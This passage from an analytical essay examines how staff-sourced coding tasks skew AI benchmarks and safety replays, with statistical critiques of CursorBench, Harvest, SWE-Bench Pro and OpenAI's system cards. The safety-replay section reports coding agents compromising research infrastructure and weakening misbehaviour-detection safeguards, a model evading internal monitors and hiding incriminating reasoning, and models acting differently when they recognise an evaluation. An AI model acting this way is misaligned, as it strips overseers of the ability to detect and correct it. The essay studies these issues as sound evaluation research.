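An outsider can also look at results instead of tasks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks with their historical rate of improvement. It estimated that progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR sampled the right company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning about the cause.

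### Reading staff results as general ability

A figure that describes OpenAI's research well can mislead when applied to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much less capable in the real world than influential forecasts suggest. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. For the same models, a projection based on METR's benchmark is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. For the leading model in September 2026, the projection is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

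Naam is right that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can check, and that real work is messier. This is good evidence against assuming that an agent with a long benchmark horizon can do any research job of that length. It's weaker evidence about what agents can do in most workplaces, because the comparison involves several differences besides the messiness of the tasks.

The two sets of estimates may describe different people's time. METR estimates the time a newcomer would need, and in its earlier experiment, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the company's systems, putting both on the same basis would shrink the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold.

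Requests that no agent could complete unaided also make the 80% level much harder to reach. If 15% of researchers' requests are like that, perhaps because the idea doesn't work or the researcher has to make a decision partway through, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Benchmark builders try to remove such tasks, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified illustrates, so the same agent will have a longer horizon on a benchmark.

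A customer would be just as wrong to expect agents to complete 46% of their own two-to-four-hour jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's workers use agents far more intensively than its customers do, and the workers have learned which jobs suit agents. That experience would raise their completion rate relative to the customer's. Their research may also be harder than the customer's work, which would lower it, and the staff data alone can't show which effect is larger.

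### Replaying past tasks to check safety

Staff usage can also help a company decide whether a new model is safe enough to use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had it repeat tasks that employees had previously given to Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, received 73.

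If the flags are independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's rate is 47% of Sol's, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 70%. Several flags might come from the same kind of task, which would make the result less certain. But even if that doubled the variance, the interval would be 26% to 83%, which still excludes equal rates.

Tasks from OpenAI's own staff are the right ones to replay when testing agents for use within the company. Its agents work on systems where mistakes can be serious. In July 2026, OpenAI had to shut down a service used for training after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, it reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect problematic AI behaviour. A test made only from customers' tasks could easily give agents no opportunity to compromise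 research infrastructure or weaken such safeguards.

The replay was still limited to tasks whose workspace OpenAI could recover and in which the original agent had used at least one tool. Excluding conversations without tool use makes sense, because an agent that only answers questions has less opportunity to cause damage. The workspace rule is more worrying, because a running training cluster or a changing database is harder to restore than a folder of code. OpenAI may therefore have lost some of the tasks in which misbehaviour would do the most harm.

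Fewer flags could also mean that the monitors missed more. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. If the two models misbehaved equally often and the monitors caught 90% of Sol's cases, these results would mean that the monitors caught only 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely on ordinary tasks, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI also warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation.

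### What a replay predicts for customers

The staff replay is a better guide to which model is safer than to how often customers will see problems. If Astra improved by a similar amount on all kinds of work, customers should also see about half as many serious flags per task as with Sol. But their rate could be much higher or lower than 63 per 100,000, because customers ask for different things than staff do and give agents different permissions.

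OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations for GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, comes much closer to sampling customers. The original conversations were with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI left out those with images or other media and those from users who withhold their data.

That replay predicted only two significant changes, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold that would flag a category with no real change up to 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could be a false alarm. A replay of staff coding tasks would be unlikely to detect either change, even with millions of tasks.

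OpenAI was also able to check the ChatGPT replay by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own past replies and comparing the simulated rate of violations with the rate in real use. The two rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and OpenAI found most of the discrepancies consistent with chance. This supports the replay method for the conversations OpenAI could sample, but it can't show whether people who withhold their data have different conversations, which is plausible if they are more likely to discuss private or sensitive subjects.

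The two replays also test different behaviour. Rewriting one reply can reveal prohibited content, but an agent may do harm only after dozens of steps. The ChatGPT replay samples more suitable people for predicting customers' experience and the Codex replay uses a more suitable kind of task for predicting what an agent will do, but neither covers customers' use of coding agents.

### Harms that staff never produce

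A staff sample can make a model look more capable than it will be for others, because employees know how to write requests and when to step in. It can also make the model look safer, because employees have little reason to attempt fraud, plan violence or trick the model into breaking its rules. Few of them are under 18. OpenAI tests Astra separately on harmful requests drawn from customer traffic and on attacks by people and automated systems, and it has further tests for younger users.

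More staff tasks wouldn't fill this gap. If a problem never appears in n independent tasks, its true rate is probably below 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. For 54,218 tasks, the limit is 5.5 per 100,000. But this limit applies only to the staff's tasks, not to kinds of requests they never make.

Even a rare kind of request could noticeably change the overall rate of serious misbehavior. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks involve something that OpenAI's employees never do, and the model seriously misbehaves in 2% of those. That would add 20 cases per 100,000 tasks. If the rate in customers' other tasks matched Astra's in the staff replay, the overall rate would rise by about a third.

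Staff use of a model can also create risks that most customers' use does not. OpenAI's researchers run many agents at once and let them work on the company's own training and monitoring systems. A replay of staff tasks could therefore find more attempts to weaken an AI monitor than a sample of customers' tasks would, yet contain no requests for help with fraud.

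## How can the skew be reduced or made visible?

Reweighting the staff's tasks to match customers' work takes little effort, but it can't add kinds of work that the staff never do. To test those, a company has to get tasks from outside. Every outside source also leaves some people out, so its value depends on whether it includes people the staff test misses.

### Paying outside experts to write tasks

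Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode with more than 20 developers who maintain 36 well-known open-source projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, including time spent testing their own grading by writing a lazy solution that might wrongly pass and a valid alternative that might wrongly fail. The set has 150 tasks, so it took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

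The variety of codebases is a big advantage. If results on two tasks from the same codebase have a correlation of 0.02, the design-effect formula implies that 150 tasks spread evenly over 36 projects provide about as much information as 141 independent tasks. Harvest's 132 tasks all come from one company's codebase, so they would provide only about as much as 36 independent tasks.

The people are still unusual, though, because maintainers of famous projects are probably even more expert than a developer's staff. FrontierCode also contains no private commercial code and no work by beginners, and it depends on the maintainers' taste. In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 kept failing because it used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same, but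 the maintainer wants every line to go through the function in case somebody changes it later. Someone writing a quick script for their own use might not care.

Cognition also chose the mix of task difficulty. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the model would satisfy a typical programmer.

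### Private code from other companies

SWE-Bench Pro includes 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks but 17.8% of the private ones. GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%, respectively.

Newer results come from Morph, a company that serves coding models and copied Scale's scores in September 2026. These four models ran in the same harness on both sets:

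| Model | Public code | Startups' code | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Morph also lists much larger drops for some older models, but those are less reliable. For example, it puts GPT-5 at 41.8% on public code and 14.9% on the startups' code. The 41.8% seems to come from a later run with different settings, since Scale originally compared the 14.9% with 23.1%.

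The margin of error on each drop in the table is about 7 points, so Opus 4.6's drop could be due to chance. The ranking also changes, with GPT-5.4 leading Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code but trailing it by 3.7 on the startups' code. That 10.9-point swing is slightly larger than its margin of error of at most about 10 points, so it's decent evidence that moving to different codebases can reorder leading models.

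The cause is harder to determine. Models may have seen some of the public code in training, or the startups' code may be harder. Copying could also have affected the scores. Morph cites a bug report in which Opus 4.6, running in this harness, found the known fix in the project history for 21 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Scale hasn't said publicly whether its own runs used a corrected version.

The startups' tasks reduce the skew from using a single codebase, but not the skew from how staff write to agents. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that experts turned code changes into clear problem statements and lists of requirements, so the tasks aren't requests that anyone typed into an agent. The set also leaves out large, old companies and any startup that wouldn't share its code. A company like Cursor could make a similar arrangement with a few customers and keep their original prompts, although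 it would have to negotiate with each one.

### Sessions from the wider public

*SWE-chat* already has original prompts from more than 700 public repositories, and it has the long conversations that Harvest leaves out. It reports that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns. But the developers all work in public repositories and chose to log their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

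*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a system that turned some of these sessions into tests. It groups code changes made in the same session within 24 hours of each other. A language model then discards unrelated conversations and divides the rest into pieces of work with one goal each. Another agent reads all the user's requests and writes a single task description, and a third writes the tests.

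This approach recovers a lot of work that Meta's rules would drop. In 87.6% of the tasks, the description includes something the user added or changed after the opening message. Most reference solutions also changed no test files, so a pipeline that relied on the developers' own tests would probably have lost many of these tasks.

SessionFarmer also has strict selection rules. It started with 5,851 sessions and removed 964 because of the project's licence, 156 because the repository was unreachable and 919 because the transcript wasn't in Claude Code's format. Later stages left 242 tasks from 61 repositories. Lu and colleagues excluded work that needed outside credentials and changes of fewer than 100 lines. The size limit alone would remove more than half of Harvest.

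The descriptions average 374 words, so the test no longer measures whether an agent can understand a terse request. *SWE-chat* mentions another approach, SWE-Together, which keeps the conversation going with a simulated user. Its results depend on how well the simulator imitates a real person.

Lu and colleagues ran the same pipeline on 375 sessions from a private company repository, which produced 56 tasks. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of staff and public usage. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 25–26% of the public tasks and 16–21% of the company tasks, depending on the harness. With only 56 company tasks, the margin of error is around 10 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

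The AI judge's code-quality checks gave a clearer sign of a difference. The judge rejected 2.1% of working solutions to public tasks and 12.6% of those to company tasks, although the public figure covers four models and the company figure covers only Terra. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the company's stricter architecture and local conventions. If they're right, a staff test that grades style will partly measure how well a model picks up one company's habits.

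One clear advantage of the company set was that engineers who had written the original code could review the tasks. They accepted the task description in all 52 reviews that reached it. Anyone can inspect the public set, and using public sessions may also reduce the advantage a developer has on an evaluation it builds, but with more contamination.

### Checking scores against customers' experience

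A company with many customers can also test its agent on them directly. Heule and Katz describe how Cursor gives different groups of users different versions of its harness and compares the results. If Cursor assigns the versions at random, differences in what users ask for should average out across the groups.

Cursor measures quality partly by Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. It also uses a language model to judge from the user's reply to the agent's first answer whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error message probably wasn't. In one experiment, a more expensive model for summarising context made almost no difference to quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

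If CursorBench ranked models in the same order as experiments like these, that would be strong evidence that the staff's tasks predict what Cursor's customers experience, even if Cursor didn't know exactly how its staff and customers differ. The comparison could also reveal a home advantage for Composer, if it did better on the staff test than its results with customers would predict.

Cursor announced a "hybrid online-offline eval process" for comparing models in March 2026. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability*, Cursor published a chart to argue that CursorBench agrees better than other tests with measures of users' experience. The commentary's readings from the chart don't all match Cursor's own table, so they are a poor basis for calculating how close the agreement is. For example, the commentary lists Composer 1.5 at about 48.0 on CursorBench, while Cursor reports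 44.2%.

The commentary lists nine models, so even a correlation of 0.9 between their staff scores and customer results would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.98. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get when the models range from weak to strong, so it wouldn't show that CursorBench can correctly order two models three points apart.

The Keep Rate also has a weakness. In the *SWE-chat* data, users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% where they shared the work. The agent may have written better code in the first kind of session, or users may have checked it less. A model that leads users to check less could get a higher Keep Rate without writing better code.

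These experiments also need a lot of data. A company needs about 39,000 independent sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in a success rate near 50%. Cursor probably has enough users for that, but a smaller company may not.

Agreement would still be evidence only about people who chose Cursor and work in its harness. A programmer who uses the same model through another tool, or whose employer doesn't allow Cursor, isn't in the experiment. That hardly matters for Cursor's own product decisions, but many people who read its leaderboard are choosing a model to use somewhere else.

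### Keeping the code out of training

None of these sources of tasks prevents a company from training its model on the code behind its own test. One safeguard is to exclude that code from the training data, as Cursor promised to do for future models after the Grok 4.5 leak. The exclusion also has to cover logs of staff sessions, which contain pieces of the code, and output from older models, which can give a new model some familiarity with it. This removes some useful training data, so it isn't worth doing for a test that only has to describe the work of the company's own engineers.

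The company can help catch mistakes by putting a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in its files. Before training, the company can search the data for the string and remove any file that contains it. After training, it can check whether the model has learned the string.

Suppose the company generates 1,000 strings, puts one, chosen at random, in the code, and keeps the other 999 out of all its data. It then measures how well the trained model predicts each string. If the code never reached the training data, the planted string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best, so ranking first would be strong evidence of a leak. A lower rank wouldn't rule out a leak, because the model might not have memorized a string it saw once, or a cleaning step might have removed the string and left the code. Outsiders can't run this check on a private codebase unless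 the company gives an auditor the strings and access to the model's probabilities.

Meta relies on tasks newer than a model's training cutoff, which Jha and colleagues describe as a natural defence against contamination. Such tasks stop a model from memorising the engineer's solution, provided the cutoff covers every stage of training and not just the first.

However, a new bug in an old codebase is still surrounded by old code. If a tenth of the code changes every three months, a model trained on a six-month-old copy has already seen about 81% of the current version. That can help the model with a bug that nobody had reported when it was trained. Jha and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks through each refresh so that scores stay comparable over time, but those tasks have had the longest time to leak.

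To detect a model's familiarity with its code, a company needs a second codebase that it keeps out of training. Scale has done something like this with SWE-Bench Pro by holding back 858 tasks drawn from a separate group of open-source projects. A company with several products could exclude one product's code and its engineers' sessions from training, and avoid using that product's tasks to tune the harness.

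The company can then check how far its model's lead over rivals shrinks on the second codebase. But the same sort of people probably wrote both codebases, so the comparison would miss any advantage from training on the staff's style of request. The company would also be tempted to set aside a small or unimportant product, which might not resemble its main work. A codebase from a willing customer would solve more of the problem but would require another agreement.

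### What a builder should publish

Publishing how a test was made takes very little effort and lets readers judge whether the score applies to them, though it doesn't remove the skew. The table lists the most useful facts. It is based on Cursor's technical report, its disclosure about Grok 4.5, its current leaderboard, and the paper by Jha and colleagues. "Not given" means these documents don't include the information.

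| What to publish | CursorBench | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the tasks | Cursor's engineers for version 3, "real Cursor sessions" for 4.1 | Meta's engineers, all using one coding assistant |
| How many people, and how many tasks each | Not given | Not given |
| Number of tasks | Not given | 132 |
| Languages | Not given | Shares given, with Hack the largest |
| What each filter removed | Not given | Rough totals and some losses by task type |
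| Incumbent model | Not given | Not given |
| Harness | Cursor's own | Two harnesses, with their main differences |
| Overlap with training | An accidental leak affecting Grok 4.5 | Meta says models haven't seen the code |
| Results by task type | Types listed, but no shares or scores | Shares given, but no scores |

Cursor doesn't publish the number of tasks in CursorBench, which is a serious gap. In Cursor's 4.1 results, Gemini 4 Neon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.1 points when each runs at its best setting. If the two models get different results on 20% of tasks, the test needs about 460 independent tasks for that lead to exceed its margin of error. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but readers can't work out which differences are small. Publishing the number of tasks would largely fix this without revealing any private code.

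Cursor lists the cost per task for each CursorBench result, such as $10.67 for Gemini 4 Neon at one setting and $48.11 for Fable 5.2. A gap that large is useful to know even if a customer's own tasks would cost somewhat different amounts. But readers can't tell whether the benchmark's tasks resemble their own work, because Cursor names the types of problem without saying how common each one is. Epoch AI also reports CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

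Harvest is much easier to judge. A Python programmer can see that only 25 of its tasks are in Python, so even a separate score for those would have a margin of error of about 20 points. But nobody outside Meta can reweight the results without solve rates by task type. If the incumbent was one of the five models tested, it may also have had an advantage, and readers can't tell which model that would be. They also can't rule out that a few engineers supplied most of the tasks.

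A builder can disclose more about its filters, as Lu and colleagues do by reporting how many sessions each early rule removed and how many pieces of work remained at later stages. *SWE-chat* estimates how missing sessions could change a result. Its logged sessions averaged 73.2 out of 100 for success. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without being logged, and each deserved a zero, the average would fall to 65.9. If 30% were missing, it would fall to 51.2.

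Meta or Cursor could publish the same kind of range for requests that never became tasks. Suppose only half of Meta engineers' requests pass Harvest's filters, and the best model would solve between 30% and 60% of the rest. Its solve rate on all requests would then be between 44% and 59%, compared with the 58.2% that Meta reports. The company could narrow that range by having engineers grade the model's answers to a random sample of the rejected requests by hand.
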